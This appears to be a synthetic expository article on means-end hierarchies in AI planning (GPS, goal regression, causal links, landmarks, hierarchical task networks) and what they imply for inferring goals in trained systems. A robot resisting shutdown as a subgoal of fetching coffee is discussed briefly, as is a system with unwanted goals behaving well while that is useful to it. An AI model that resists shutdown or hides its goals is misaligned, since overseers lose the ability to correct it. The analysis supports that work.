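# Means-end hierarchies from planning and BDI agents as models of AI goals

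## What it means to pursue one goal for the sake of another

A means-end hierarchy is a structure that links each goal or task to the subgoals or actions that serve it. Someone who hunts for the car keys in order to drive, and drives in order to buy chocolate, is working down a small one. The goal at the top, which the person pursues for its own sake, is the final goal. A goal that the person pursues because it helps to reach another goal is an instrumental goal, and any goal that sits below another in the hierarchy is a subgoal. (Philosophers and AI researchers dispute where exactly means stop and ends begin, but these definitions will do to start with.)

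In the late 1950s, artificial intelligence researchers wanted programs that could solve a problem by setting up smaller ones. The field later developed three exact forms of the means-end hierarchy. Goal regression works backwards from a goal to the conditions that must hold before an action can achieve it. Hierarchical task networks use predefined recipes to break a large task into smaller ones. Belief-desire-intention programs keep a running record of the goals and plans they have committed to. In each case, someone wrote either the hierarchy or the program that builds it, so anyone can inspect the hierarchy directly.

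Nobody writes a list of goals for today's large AI systems. Training adjusts a system's numerical weights until its behaviour scores well. An inspector who wants to know the system's goals has to infer them from its behaviour, anything it writes about its plans, and its activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. The classical forms give the inspector something definite to look for, but the system may not contain it.

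### A robot in a locked room

An agent is a system, with or without a body, that chooses actions in some environment. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) count both robots and web-based service agents as agents in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook. A state is the way the environment is at one moment, and an action changes one state into another. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the goal is met. A planner is a program that searches for plans.

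To search, a planner needs a description of each action. The form used in most later work comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described each action by its name, its preconditions (the facts that must hold before an agent can carry it out) and its effects, given as a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Any fact on neither list stays the same. An earlier system had needed special axioms to establish, for instance, that objects do not move when the robot does.

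Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, set out a simplified version in which a state $s$ is just a set of facts. An agent can take action $a$ in $s$ if all of $a$'s preconditions are in $s$, and the new state is

$$s' = (s \cup \mathrm{add}(a)) \setminus \mathrm{del}(a).$$

Now take a robot in a room with a locked door and a closed window. A key lies on the table, and there is an empty hook on the wall. The robot has six actions:

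| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch-key | inside, key-on-table | has-key | key-on-table |
| unlock-door | inside, has-key | door-open | nothing |
| walk-out | inside, door-open | outside | inside |
| open-window | inside | window-open | nothing |
| climb-out | inside, window-open | outside | inside |
| hang-key | inside, has-key | key-on-hook | has-key |

The initial state is {inside, key-on-table}. Any fact missing from the set is false, so the door and the window are both shut. If the goal is {outside}, the sequence fetch-key, unlock-door, walk-out is a plan. The state after the first action is {inside, has-key}, after the second {inside, has-key, door-open}, and after the third {outside, has-key, door-open}, which contains the goal. A shorter plan is open-window, climb-out.

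The action hang-key helps with neither route. It serves a different goal the robot might have, key-on-hook. Once the robot hangs up the key, it can't get it back, because fetch-key works only on a key that is on the table. To hang up the key and also leave by the door, the robot must therefore unlock the door first, then hang up the key, then walk out. The seven facts that describe this world could combine in 128 ways, but only 17 of those combinations can arise from the initial state.

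### Serving a goal, given some beliefs

Having the key serves the goal of getting outside only by way of a belief that connects the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the role of belief with the chocolate-buyer above. On the way out of the house, the shopper hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and takes the keys back out of the pocket. The shopper wants chocolate as much as before (and orders a chocolate pizza), so the final goal has not changed. Only a belief has changed, but the entire chain of subgoals depended on that belief, so the shopper drops them.

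Whether a subgoal serves a goal depends on beliefs about the world. For a planner, these beliefs are its description of the current state and its table of actions. Given those beliefs, a subgoal $g$ serves a goal $G$ if some plan for $G$, with no superfluous steps, contains a step that makes $g$ true and a later step that needs $g$. In this sense, the subgoal has-key serves the goal outside even for a robot that leaves by the window. Whether a particular robot is *pursuing* the key in order to get outside is a separate question, and much harder to settle.

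The beliefs need not be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with what she thinks is gin, but is actually petrol. The mixing serves her end relative to her beliefs but not relative to the facts. Similarly, a robot may fetch a key that fits only the cupboard. An observer who knows this, but forgets that the robot may not, will look for some other purpose behind the fetching.

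The examples in the same entry show that "means" is a loose term for several different relations. Flicking a switch causes the light to go on, registering for a conference fulfils a precondition of attending it, playing one measure is part of playing the sonata, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have prevented something else. The robot's key, like the conference registration, fulfils a precondition, which is the case that goal regression handles. Playing a measure of the sonata is closer to what a task network describes.

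Yudkowsky's essay also gives a reason not to expect subgoals in every competent agent. It describes an ideal decision-maker that consists of possible outcomes, possible actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. Suppose a sister with pneumonia survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, and that her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. The expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the decision-maker gives the penicillin. No quantity in that calculation is an instrumental goal. Such an agent could get out of the locked room by scoring each possible sequence of actions as a whole.

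Instrumental goals reappear once there are too many sequences to score. It then pays to find a condition B that reliably leads to C, and afterwards to look for something that leads to B. They are a shortcut in the computation, and the shortcut fails wherever B stops leading to C. (A robot that snaps the key in two while picking it up has the key, in a manner of speaking.)

### The General Problem Solver

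Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built an early program around this shortcut, the General Problem Solver (GPS), whose first version dates from 1957. Their 1959 paper *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* introduces its main technique, means-ends analysis, with the example of a parent who has to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is one of distance. A car changes distance, but this car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the mechanics there don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent must next find a telephone.

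GPS does the same with "objects" (for present purposes, states) and "operators" (actions). It has three types of goal, and each calls on the others:

- To *transform* one object into another, the program compares them, picks out a difference, sets up the goal of reducing that difference, and then sets up the goal of transforming the result into the target.
- To *reduce* a difference, it looks for an operator that affects differences of that sort and sets up the goal of applying it. A table of connections lists which operators affect which differences.
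- To *apply* an operator, it checks whether the object has the form that the operator requires. If not, getting the object into that form becomes a new transform goal.

In the last step, a means temporarily becomes an end. In the locked room, the initial state and the goal differ in location. Two actions change location, and suppose the program picks walk-out. That action needs an open door, and the door is shut, so opening it becomes the next goal. Only unlock-door can do this, and it needs the key. Fetch-key gets the key, and its preconditions already hold. The program can now apply fetch-key, then unlock-door, then walk-out.

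A procedure like this could easily go in circles, and GPS guards against that by ranking differences from hard to easy and rejecting subgoals that represent no progress. Newell and his co-authors show a run in which the program turns the logical formula R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. Partway through, it must change a connective, but the first rule it finds can't apply until some connective has changed. GPS rejects the subgoal of making that change because it is no easier than the goal it came from, and tries another rule. The derivation takes three rule applications and sixteen goals.

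Those sixteen goals were data in the machine's memory. Newell (1963) writes in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that each goal took up about 100 to 150 words of storage. He describes the program as always being at one node in a network of goals, from which it moves up to the goal above or down to a new subgoal. Anyone who wanted to know why GPS was trying to apply a given operator could look up the goal above it.

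But Newell and colleagues called the principle of replacing a goal with a set of easier goals only a heuristic, and pointed out that no chess or checkers program written up to then made essential use of it. So programs that played to win without a hierarchy of subgoals are about as old as GPS.

### Three places where a hierarchy may lie

A trained system normally comes to the inspector as a policy: a mapping from situations to actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write it as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability that an agent with learned parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. A plan covers one starting point. A policy covers every state the agent might find itself in, and it need not contain anything that looks like a plan. Here are two policies for a robot in the locked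 room:

- *Policy A.* If the door is open, walk out. Otherwise, if you have the key, unlock the door. Otherwise fetch the key.
- *Policy B.* If the key is on the table, fetch it. Otherwise, if the door is shut, unlock it. Otherwise walk out.

Both produce the sequence fetch-key, unlock-door, walk-out from the usual initial state, and neither contains the fact *outside*. Whether a robot running one of them has the goal of getting outside, with getting the key as a subgoal, depends on where one takes the hierarchy to be. There are three candidates.

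The means-end relation may lie in the designer's specification. The designer wanted the robot to leave the room, perhaps wrote down the steps of getting the key, opening the door and exiting, and rewarded the robot in training for reaching the far side of the door. Someone could know all of this and still not know what the training produced.

The relation between the two goals may lie in the pattern of behaviour. On this view, having a goal means behaving in a way that the goal predicts well. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises it as the claim that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only about how well a description in terms of beliefs and desires fits it. But several descriptions usually fit. In *Goal-Directedness is in the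 Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how anyone could tell a system directed at one set of facts from a system directed at the same set plus one more. In the locked-room example, the robot that takes the door route ends up outside *and* holding the key, so perhaps that was its goal. An observer who assumes that the robot wastes no steps would even have to prefer this reading, because a robot that only wanted to be outside would have gone through the window.

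The relation between a goal and its subgoals may also lie in the mechanism that produces the behaviour, as it did in GPS. To find it there, an inspector looks for internal states that represent the goal and its subgoals and that influence the choice of action. There is evidence that some trained networks plan ahead internally. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this approach assumes that goals correspond to distinct internal states and that we can say what those states mean. The objection is fair, but the search can be worthwhile even if the network doesn't explicitly represent "I want the key", because behaviour alone leaves too many explanations open. As Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well for as long as good behaviour is useful to it.

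Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew nearly the same three-way division in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The base objective is the one training uses to select the system. The behavioural objective is the one the system's behaviour appears to optimise. The mesa-objective is the one a learned system uses in its own optimisation, if it does any. Policies A and B do none, so they have no mesa-objective. In GPS all three places hold more or less the same hierarchy, so nobody needed to distinguish them in 1959.

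### What an inspector wants to know

Someone inspecting a trained system wants to know which subgoals it has, what each is for, and what would make the system drop them. A list of subgoals alone is of little use. For example, when a robot reaches for a key on a table, an observer can easily tell that it is trying to get the key, but not whether it is doing so in order to leave or to tidy up.

The inspector can test the last item, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on it. In its simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. If the door is guaranteed to be open, fetching the key first is no better for the robot than walking straight out, so the robot fetched the key partly to open the door. If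 the table is guaranteed to be empty, the robot still needs the key to get out, so clearing the table was a side effect.

When the test is run with the door already open, policy A walks out and policy B goes to the table first. Policy B therefore doesn't get the key for the sake of opening the door, at least not in any sense that affects its behaviour, although the two policies would look the same over a thousand ordinary runs. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it keeps choosing well when its surroundings change, and it must adapt its behaviour only to gain utility. Policy B meets neither condition. How many trained systems resemble policy B is an empirical question. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar experiment on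 a language model agent, with a key in a grid and the door removed.

The answer can matter much more than it does for keys. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee, whose necessary steps include acquiring the beans, operating the espresso machine and resisting any attempt to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If the robot resists for the sake of the coffee, it should stop resisting once the coffee is on the table, or once somebody guarantees that the coffee will come anyway. If training has instead left it with something like policy B, a disposition to resist that no longer depends on what the resistance was good for, it will keep resisting in both cases.

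## Subgoals as preconditions: goal regression

The General Problem Solver found subgoals by comparing the current state with the goal state. Goal regression derives them from the action descriptions alone. It starts with the facts that should hold after an action and computes which facts must hold before it. Those earlier facts become the new subgoals, and the same operation is applied to them.

Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, give the standard definition. A goal $g$ is a set of facts. A planner can regress $g$ through an action $a$ only if $a$ adds at least one fact in $g$ and deletes none:

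$$\mathrm{add}(a) \cap g \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{del}(a) \cap g = \emptyset.$$

The result is

$$\mathrm{regr}(g, a) = (g \setminus \mathrm{add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a).$$

In words: cross off whatever the action supplies, keep the rest of the goal, and put in whatever the action requires.

### Backwards out of the locked room

Suppose the goal is {outside} and the planner tries the door.

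1. *Walk-out* adds outside and deletes inside, which is not in the goal. Crossing off outside leaves nothing, and the preconditions bring in two facts: {inside, door-open}.
2. *Unlock-door* adds door-open and deletes nothing. Crossing off door-open leaves inside, and the preconditions are inside and has-key: {inside, has-key}.
3. *Fetch-key* adds has-key and deletes key-on-table, which is not in the set. The result is {inside, key-on-table}.

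Both of these facts hold in the initial state, so the planner stops and reads off the actions in reverse order. If it had started with climb-out, it would have reached {inside, window-open} and then, through open-window, just {inside}. Regressing a goal through a given action is a simple calculation, but the planner has to search for which action to use, and it may have to back up and try another.

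Each intermediate set describes every state from which the rest of the plan works. For example, the set {inside, has-key} covers states with the window open and states with it shut, because the window doesn't affect a robot that leaves by the door. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a robot must bring a cake from the backyard into a kitchen where there is also a dog. The dog is part of the initial state but never appears in the regressed goal.

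They use this to turn single plans into general rules. Their program solves some small training problems, regresses each goal through its plan, and stores a rule at every stage: if these conditions hold and the goal is not yet met, carry out the rest of the plan. Where several rules apply, the one with the fewest steps left goes first. Applied by hand to the door plan (the program itself looks for shortest plans, so it would pick the window), this gives:

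- if the door is open, walk out;
- if you have the key, unlock the door and walk out;
- if the key is on the table, fetch it, unlock the door and walk out.

Without the clause about the goal, this is policy A from the locked-room example, so a policy can contain the result of regressing a goal without containing the goal itself.

### Several goals at once

If the robot should also hang up the key, the goal is {outside, key-on-hook}. Regressing through walk-out gives {key-on-hook, inside, door-open}. Suppose the planner next tries unlock-door, which gives {key-on-hook, inside, has-key}. Hang-key would supply key-on-hook, but the planner can't regress through it because it deletes has-key, which is also in the set. Fetch-key leads to a set in which the key must be on the hook and on the table at the same time. If the planner backs up and tries hang-key before unlock-door, it gets {inside, door-open,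 has-key}, then {inside, has-key}, then {inside, key-on-table}. Read forwards, the plan is fetch-key, unlock-door, hang-key, walk-out, with hang-key after unlock-door because of the condition on deletions.

Planning for each goal separately and carrying out the plans one after the other can fail, though it would be simpler. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The robot can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

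If the robot starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it must take A off again to put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", it can do that at once, but then A is at the bottom of a pile of three, and the robot must take the pile apart to get at it. Either way, it has to undo the first goal to achieve the second.

*Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans* (Nau, 1993) gives the best plan that earlier planning procedures could produce: put B on C, put B back on the table, move C to the table, put B on C, put A on B. The first two moves cancel out. Nau points out that the plan still reaches the goal, so the anomaly is a problem only for someone who cares how good the plan is. It should also worry an observer who assumes that the robot wastes no steps.

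In *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (1981, first published in 1977), Waldinger proposed a different way of combining goals, which is to make a plan for one goal and then modify it until it also achieves the other. The planner *protects* a goal it has already achieved by rejecting any change that would leave that goal false. If it can't achieve the new goal at the end of the plan without breaking a protection, it regresses the new goal through the last action and tries to achieve the regressed goal before that action.

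With the blocks, the plan for "A on B" is to move C to the table and then put A on B. At the end of this plan the robot can't put B on C, since it would first have to take A off B, and "A on B" is protected. So the planner moves "B on C" back past the last action. That action neither helps nor harms it, so the condition is unchanged, but between the two moves both B and C are clear and the robot can simply put one on the other. The plan now has three moves and no waste. Regressing the whole goal through these moves confirms it:

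| Going back through | What must hold beforehand |
|---|---|
| (the goal itself) | A on B, B on C |
| put A on B | B on C, A on table, A clear, B clear |
| put B on C | A on table, B on table, A clear, B clear, C clear |
| move C to the table | C on A, A on table, B on table, B clear, C clear |

The last row is exactly the initial state.

Another of Waldinger's examples is a program that swaps the values of two variables. If the program copies y into x, the old value of x is lost, and no later step can recover it. Moving the unmet goal to before that step shows that the program must save the old value first.

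### Recording what each step is for

Austin Tate's planner NONLIN, also from 1977, kept part of its working as *causal links*, rather than keeping only the list of actions. A causal link consists of a step that makes a fact true, the fact itself, and a later step that needs it. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, McAllester and Rosenblatt simplified Tate's procedure into an algorithm that is sound (its plans work) and complete (it finds a plan if there is one).

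Planners of this kind build *partial-order* plans, which fix the order of two steps only where there is a reason to. The plan begins with a dummy step, *start*, whose effects are the initial facts, and ends with a dummy step, *finish*, whose preconditions are the goal. The planner picks a precondition that has no link yet, finds or inserts a step that adds it, and records the link. Any new step brings its own preconditions, and the planner carries on until every precondition has a link. For the robot that must leave by the door and hang up the key, the links are:

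| Step | Makes true | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| start | key-on-table | fetch-key |
| start | inside | fetch-key, unlock-door, hang-key, walk-out |
| fetch-key | has-key | unlock-door, hang-key |
| unlock-door | door-open | walk-out |
| hang-key | key-on-hook | finish |
| walk-out | outside | finish |

A step *threatens* a link if it deletes the linked fact and could fall between the two steps that the link connects. Hang-key deletes has-key, so it threatens the link from fetch-key to unlock-door. The planner can remove a threat by putting the threatening step before the link or after it. Hang-key can't go before fetch-key, because it needs the key too, so it goes after unlock-door. Walk-out deletes inside, which hang-key needs, so it goes last. That leaves only one possible order. If the robot leaves by the window instead, the plan leaves open whether it opens the window before fetching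 the key, after hanging it up, or in between.

The links show why each step is in the plan. For example, the robot unlocks the door because the door must be open for it to walk out. In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998), Pollock calls the links' function "essentially explanatory" and adds that the explanation is useful for repairing a plan when a step fails.

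Fetch-key serves two purposes, since both unlock-door and hang-key need the key. So a means-end hierarchy need not be a tree. Nau describes a looser kind of overlap, in which an action taken for one goal makes another goal easier. For example, someone who lives two miles from both a bakery and a dairy, which are a mile apart, has a shorter trip to get milk after buying bread. Several planners search for an existing step that can serve a second goal. An inspector who has found one purpose for a step should therefore check for others.

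In the locked room, anybody could guess the answers without the links. *Explainable Planning* (2017) gives a harder case from an electricity network, where the planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that it can meet the evening peak without breaching thermal limits. The paper stresses that the causal relation there may not be evident. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* software takes a finished plan and questions like "Why do I have to execute this action at all?", and answers with a chain of logical steps in English or German. The method comes from *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, by Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, and the answers are provably correct, given the planner's description of the world.

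The same record shows which facts the robot must not change, and for how long. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, showed that a partial-order plan can still succeed under exactly the conditions found by regressing the goal through the plan. After the robot fetches the key, the rest of the plan requires {inside, has-key}. After it unlocks the door, the plan requires {inside, door-open, has-key}, and after it hangs up the key, {inside, door-open, key-on-hook}. Opening the window at any point does not affect the plan. If someone opens the door just after the robot picks up the key, the robot can skip the unlocking.

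A condition no longer has to be protected once neither the goal nor any remaining step requires it. If the robot's only goal is to get outside, it can give up the key once the door is open.

### Facts that every plan must pass through

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) looks at what all plans for a goal have in common, whereas a causal link belongs to a single plan. A *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every successful plan. The initial facts and the goal facts are trivially landmarks, and the interesting ones are the facts that must hold somewhere between the initial state and the goal.

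For the goal {outside}, has-key is not a landmark, because the robot can leave by the window. It still serves the goal because *some* plans use it. If someone nails the window shut, has-key and door-open both become landmarks. If the window still opens but the robot must also hang up the key, has-key is a landmark but door-open isn't.

Landmarks often have a natural order. Hoffmann and colleagues call it *reasonable* to achieve one landmark before another if the opposite order would force the agent to undo something and do it again. In the Sussman anomaly, A must be clear before the robot can pick it up. If the robot puts B on C first, it will have to take B off again, so clearing A comes before "B on C". For a similar reason, "B on C" comes before "A on B". Achieving the three landmarks in this order gives the three-move plan.

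Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used an approximate method to find landmarks, then gave them to existing planners as intermediate goals in eight test domains. Two versions of the planner FF became faster in all eight, sometimes dramatically, and the planner LPG became faster in about half, usually with slightly longer plans.

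Whether something is a landmark depends only on the world and the goal. With the window nailed shut, any robot that gets out must first have had the key, whether it runs a planner, policy A or policy B. Programs that infer an agent's goal from its actions can therefore use landmarks as evidence. For the same reason, we can't tell from seeing the robot pick up the key that it treats the key as a means.

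### Can an agent in the open world plan this way?

Pollock, a philosopher who also built planning software, holds that human planning is generally based on goal regression, an idea he traces back at least to Aristotle. To light a fire, someone thinks of striking a match, notes that this works only with a match and some tinder, and sets out to get them. The evidence he offers is, as he admits, little more than common sense and introspection. That is enough to make the description plausible, but it doesn't show that people plan this way when they are not watching themselves do it. (Researchers have found backward search in a small trained network too, by looking at its activations.)

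His argument about machines is more precise, and begins with the two things the fire needs, a match and tinder. Hardly any single action provides both, so the agent plans for each separately and merges the plans. The merged plan is safe only if no step in one undoes something the other needs. Before accepting the plan, standard planners check this by looking up each action's effects in a table.

But an agent acting in a complicated world has no such table. If the tinder is under the snow and the matches are in the agent's coat pocket, whether fetching one ruins the other depends on how deep the snow is, how the agent digs and what the coat is made of. The agent has to reason this out, and may have to go and look. Even if it needed only ordinary logical deduction from what it already knew, it might never get an answer. A program that lists every consequence of its knowledge will eventually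 list an interference if there is one. If there is none, the program will never be able to rule one out, so a planner that waits for it to do so will wait forever.

Pollock proves a general version. Suppose a program can list all the true statements of the form "doing A when C holds brings about G", but no program can always decide whether a given statement belongs on the list. Then no program can list exactly the correct pairs of problem and plan. He thinks people deal with this by assuming that two plans don't interfere until they find a reason to think otherwise, and by acting on the merged plan if they have found none by the time they need to act.

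*Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (Pollock 1998) describes a computer program that plans in the same provisional way. The argument therefore rules out only a procedure that finds every good plan and never proposes a bad one, not goal regression by machines in the open world. Any agent there, human or artificial, acts on plans whose steps may interfere in ways it hasn't noticed.

Pollock grants that his argument does not apply to a planner whose finite set of actions is fixed from the start. In the locked room, such a planner can find what could threaten has-key by checking the "Deletes" column, and the only such action is hang-key. It can also always determine whether a plan exists, though doing so may take a lot of computation. According to results that Nau reproduces, this problem is PSPACE-complete when the facts are simple propositions, as they are here, and the actions are given as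 part of the problem.

The reply works for warehouses and machine shops, where people have prepared the environment in advance. It doesn't solve the problem for a robot moving freely around a building, because the check is only as good as the table, and whether the table lists everything that matters is the same open-ended question as before.

### What regression needs, and what it leaves out

Regression starts from a stated goal. It can work back from {has-key} or {door-open} just as it can from {outside}, and each produces a chain of subgoals. Someone who has only a trained robot and its behaviour can therefore derive a hierarchy for every candidate goal, but the formula gives no basis for choosing among them.

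Goal regression also requires knowledge of what the actions do. *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) relaxes this requirement with a model that learns to predict, from a goal and an observation of the surroundings, which conditions the agent must satisfy first, so nobody has to write down preconditions and effects. But the subgoals are then predictions, which may be wrong even if the inspector understands the goal perfectly.

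Uncertain effects cause another problem for regression. In *Reasoning by Regression*, Bjareland and Karlsson give the example of a pin dropped on a chessboard, which may land on white, on black or across both. No prior state guarantees that the pin will touch white, so regressing "the pin is on white" through the drop yields a contradiction. They therefore use two versions of regression. The first, used for prediction, finds the states from which every outcome meets the goal. The second finds the states from which at least one outcome could meet it, and is used to reason back from an observation.

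Suppose the lock in the robot's door sometimes jams. Strict regression finds no state in which unlock-door is sure to open the door, so it drops has-key as a subgoal, although a sensible robot with no other way out would still fetch the key. The looser version keeps has-key, but would do so even if the lock jammed 99 times in 100. The planner needs probabilities to tell these cases apart, and neither version supplies them.

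Regression produces only conditions, even when the goal is stated and the actions are reliable. Chen and colleagues' rules group several actions together, but no group has a name or a purpose apart from the final goal. For a trip abroad, regression might give "has ticket", "has passport", "suitcase shut" and about forty other conditions, each correctly linked to the step that needs it. The list would not include "pack" or "get to the airport", though most travellers would describe their plans that way.

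## Subgoals as parts of a task: hierarchical task networks

Most travellers already know roughly what tasks such as "pack" and "get to the airport" involve. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts with this kind of knowledge. The planner receives a task and a library of recipes for splitting tasks into smaller ones, and it keeps splitting until only actions remain.

Georgievski and Aiello's *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) traces the idea to NOAH, a 1975 planner, and describes why it became controversial. HTN planners can be fast on large practical problems because a good recipe contains much of the solution, but someone has to write the recipes. In 2000 the International Planning Competition disqualified the HTN planner SHOP because badly written recipes had caused it to produce plans that didn't solve the problems. People then disputed whether giving a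 planner such knowledge was cheating. An inspector has less reason to object to the recipes, since they record how their author thought the work should be divided.

### Tasks, methods and decomposition

A *primitive task* is a single action that an agent performs directly, while a *compound task* must first be broken down. A *task network* is a set of tasks with constraints on their order, which may leave the order of some tasks open. Geier and Bercher, in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (2011), write it as a triple $(T, \prec, \alpha)$, where $T$ is a set of identifiers, $\prec$ records which identifiers must come before which, and $\alpha$ gives each identifier the name of a task. Because identifiers are separate from names, the same action can appear twice in one network.

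A *method* is a pair $(c, tn_m)$, where the network $tn_m$ is one way to carry out the compound task $c$. *Decomposition* replaces a task named $c$ in the current network with a copy of $tn_m$. Each new task inherits the old task's ordering constraints relative to the rest of the network. A *solution* is a network of only primitive tasks that is reachable from the initial network by decomposition and that the agent can execute from the initial state in at least one permitted order.

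For the robot in the locked room, the library might be:

| Compound task | Method | Subtasks, in this order |
|---|---|---|
| leave | by-door | fetch-key, unlock-door, walk-out |
| leave | by-window | open-window, climb-out |
| tidy | put-away | fetch-key, hang-key |

Suppose somebody tells the robot to leave.

1. The initial network contains one task, $t_1$, with the name *leave*. It is compound, and two methods apply.
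2. The planner picks by-door. It removes $t_1$ and puts in $t_2$ (fetch-key), $t_3$ (unlock-door) and $t_4$ (walk-out), with $t_2 \prec t_3 \prec t_4$. Nothing came before or after $t_1$, so there are no other constraints to carry over.
3. All three tasks are primitive, so the splitting stops. The robot can execute them in order from the initial state, so this network is a solution.

The planner can record the splits as a *decomposition tree*, with *leave* at the root and the three actions below it. Choosing the method by-window instead gives the only other solution. Many other action sequences would also get the robot out. For example, it could open the window, fetch the key and climb out, which meets the goal {outside}. But no method produces that sequence, so it isn't a solution to the task *leave*.

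### Doing something and making something true

Erol, Hendler and Nau, in *UMCP* (1994), gave HTN planning a precise semantics and a planning procedure that they proved sound and complete. They distinguish compound tasks from *goal tasks*, which are properties to make true, like the goals that regression works on. Building a house is a compound task, while having a house is a goal task that someone can also achieve by buying one. A round trip to New York is harder to express as a goal task, because the traveller ends in the same state as before the trip.

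Even knocking twice on a door is beyond a goal of the ordinary kind. An action that only adds and deletes fixed facts leaves the same state behind whether the agent performs it once or twice in a row. So if two knocks meet a goal, one knock meets it too. A method with two copies of *knock* has no such trouble. (A modeller could get round the problem by adding facts about the past, such as has-visited-New-York, or by splitting *knock* into a first knock and a second. The gap is between formalisms with the same facts and actions, and a patient modeller can often close it for a particular task.)

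Goal tasks can also appear inside methods, and there they change how the agent behaves. If somebody has left the door open, by-door still sends the robot to the table for the key, much as policy B did. Now replace the list with two smaller methods:

- to leave, achieve door-open, then walk out;
- to achieve door-open, achieve has-key, then unlock the door.

In Erol and colleagues' formalism, an agent can accomplish a goal task by doing nothing if the property already holds. So if the door is already open, the robot can walk straight out, as policy A does.

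Hierarchical task networks also let the author of a method separate the conditions an agent should bring about from those it should only check. In a method for moving one block onto another, for example, the conditions that both blocks be clear are goal tasks. The method also mentions the block on which the first one currently stands, but only to identify it, because the agent isn't meant to put the first block there. Regression gave {inside, has-key} as the condition for leaving by the door without making this distinction between the two facts. A method can make has-key something to achieve and inside something to check, so an inspector can learn more about what the author meant the robot to pursue.

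### A compound task is only a name

In the formalism that most theoretical work uses, a compound task has no preconditions or effects of its own. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) points out that such a task is just a symbol. Nothing connects the name *leave* with the fact *outside*. A library in which *leave* decomposed into *fetch-key* and *hang-key* would be equally well formed, so an inspector who relies on the names is trusting whoever chose them.

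According to *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024), the crucial feature of HTNs is that they separate what we want to do from how to do it. An HTN need not represent what each part of a task is for. The decomposition tree shows that the robot fetched the key as part of leaving, but not that the key was for the lock, although anyone could work this out from the preconditions and effects of the actions.

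Some planners give compound tasks preconditions and effects, and need a rule to ensure that the methods match them. Bercher and colleagues survey several such rules. Suppose *leave* has the precondition inside and the effect outside. The weakest rule requires only that each method have some step that needs inside and some step that adds outside. A stricter rule requires that the steps end with the robot outside whenever they can run. Another requires chains of causal links within the method that connect each precondition of the task to an effect and each effect to a precondition. By-door satisfies all three rules. Its chain runs from fetch-key, which needs inside, through has-key and door-open to walk-out, which adds outside.

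Rules of this kind can also be too strict. Russell and Norvig's version requires anything a method needs from outside to appear among the preconditions of the compound task. *Leave* would then need a key on the table even for a robot that goes out through the window.

A method can also have preconditions, which limit when the planner may use it. A precondition can explain why a planner took one route rather than another, but when it must hold depends on the software. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to ship an order and also do some maintenance that closes the loading bay for a while. The method for shipping requires an open bay. SHOP2, a successor of SHOP, checks this immediately before the method's first action. In HDDL, the standard input language of the planning competition, if the order of tasks is only partly fixed, the condition need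 only have held at some earlier point. The robot may then check the bay, close it, and ship the order through the closed bay.

In a version with five actions and 30 possible orders, HDDL's reading allows all 30 and SHOP2's allows 19. HDDL's designers chose the looser reading because they saw no easy way to translate the stricter one for ordinary planners. Oates has found an exact translation that adds two facts, which work as a lock. Checking the condition closes the lock and only the method's first action opens it, so no other action can come between the check and that first action. Until planners adopt something like this, an inspector who reads "ship, if the bay is open" needs to know which planner will run the file.

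### Plans as sentences

Methods look a lot like the rules of a grammar:

$$\textit{leave} \to \text{fetch-key unlock-door walk-out} \;\mid\; \text{open-window climb-out}$$

A hierarchical task network divides a task into subtasks much as a grammar divides a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Compound tasks correspond to grammatical categories, actions to words, and plans to sentences. Höller, Behnke and colleagues used this likeness in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (2014) to measure a formalism's *expressive power*, meaning which sets of action sequences it can define as the ways of performing a task.

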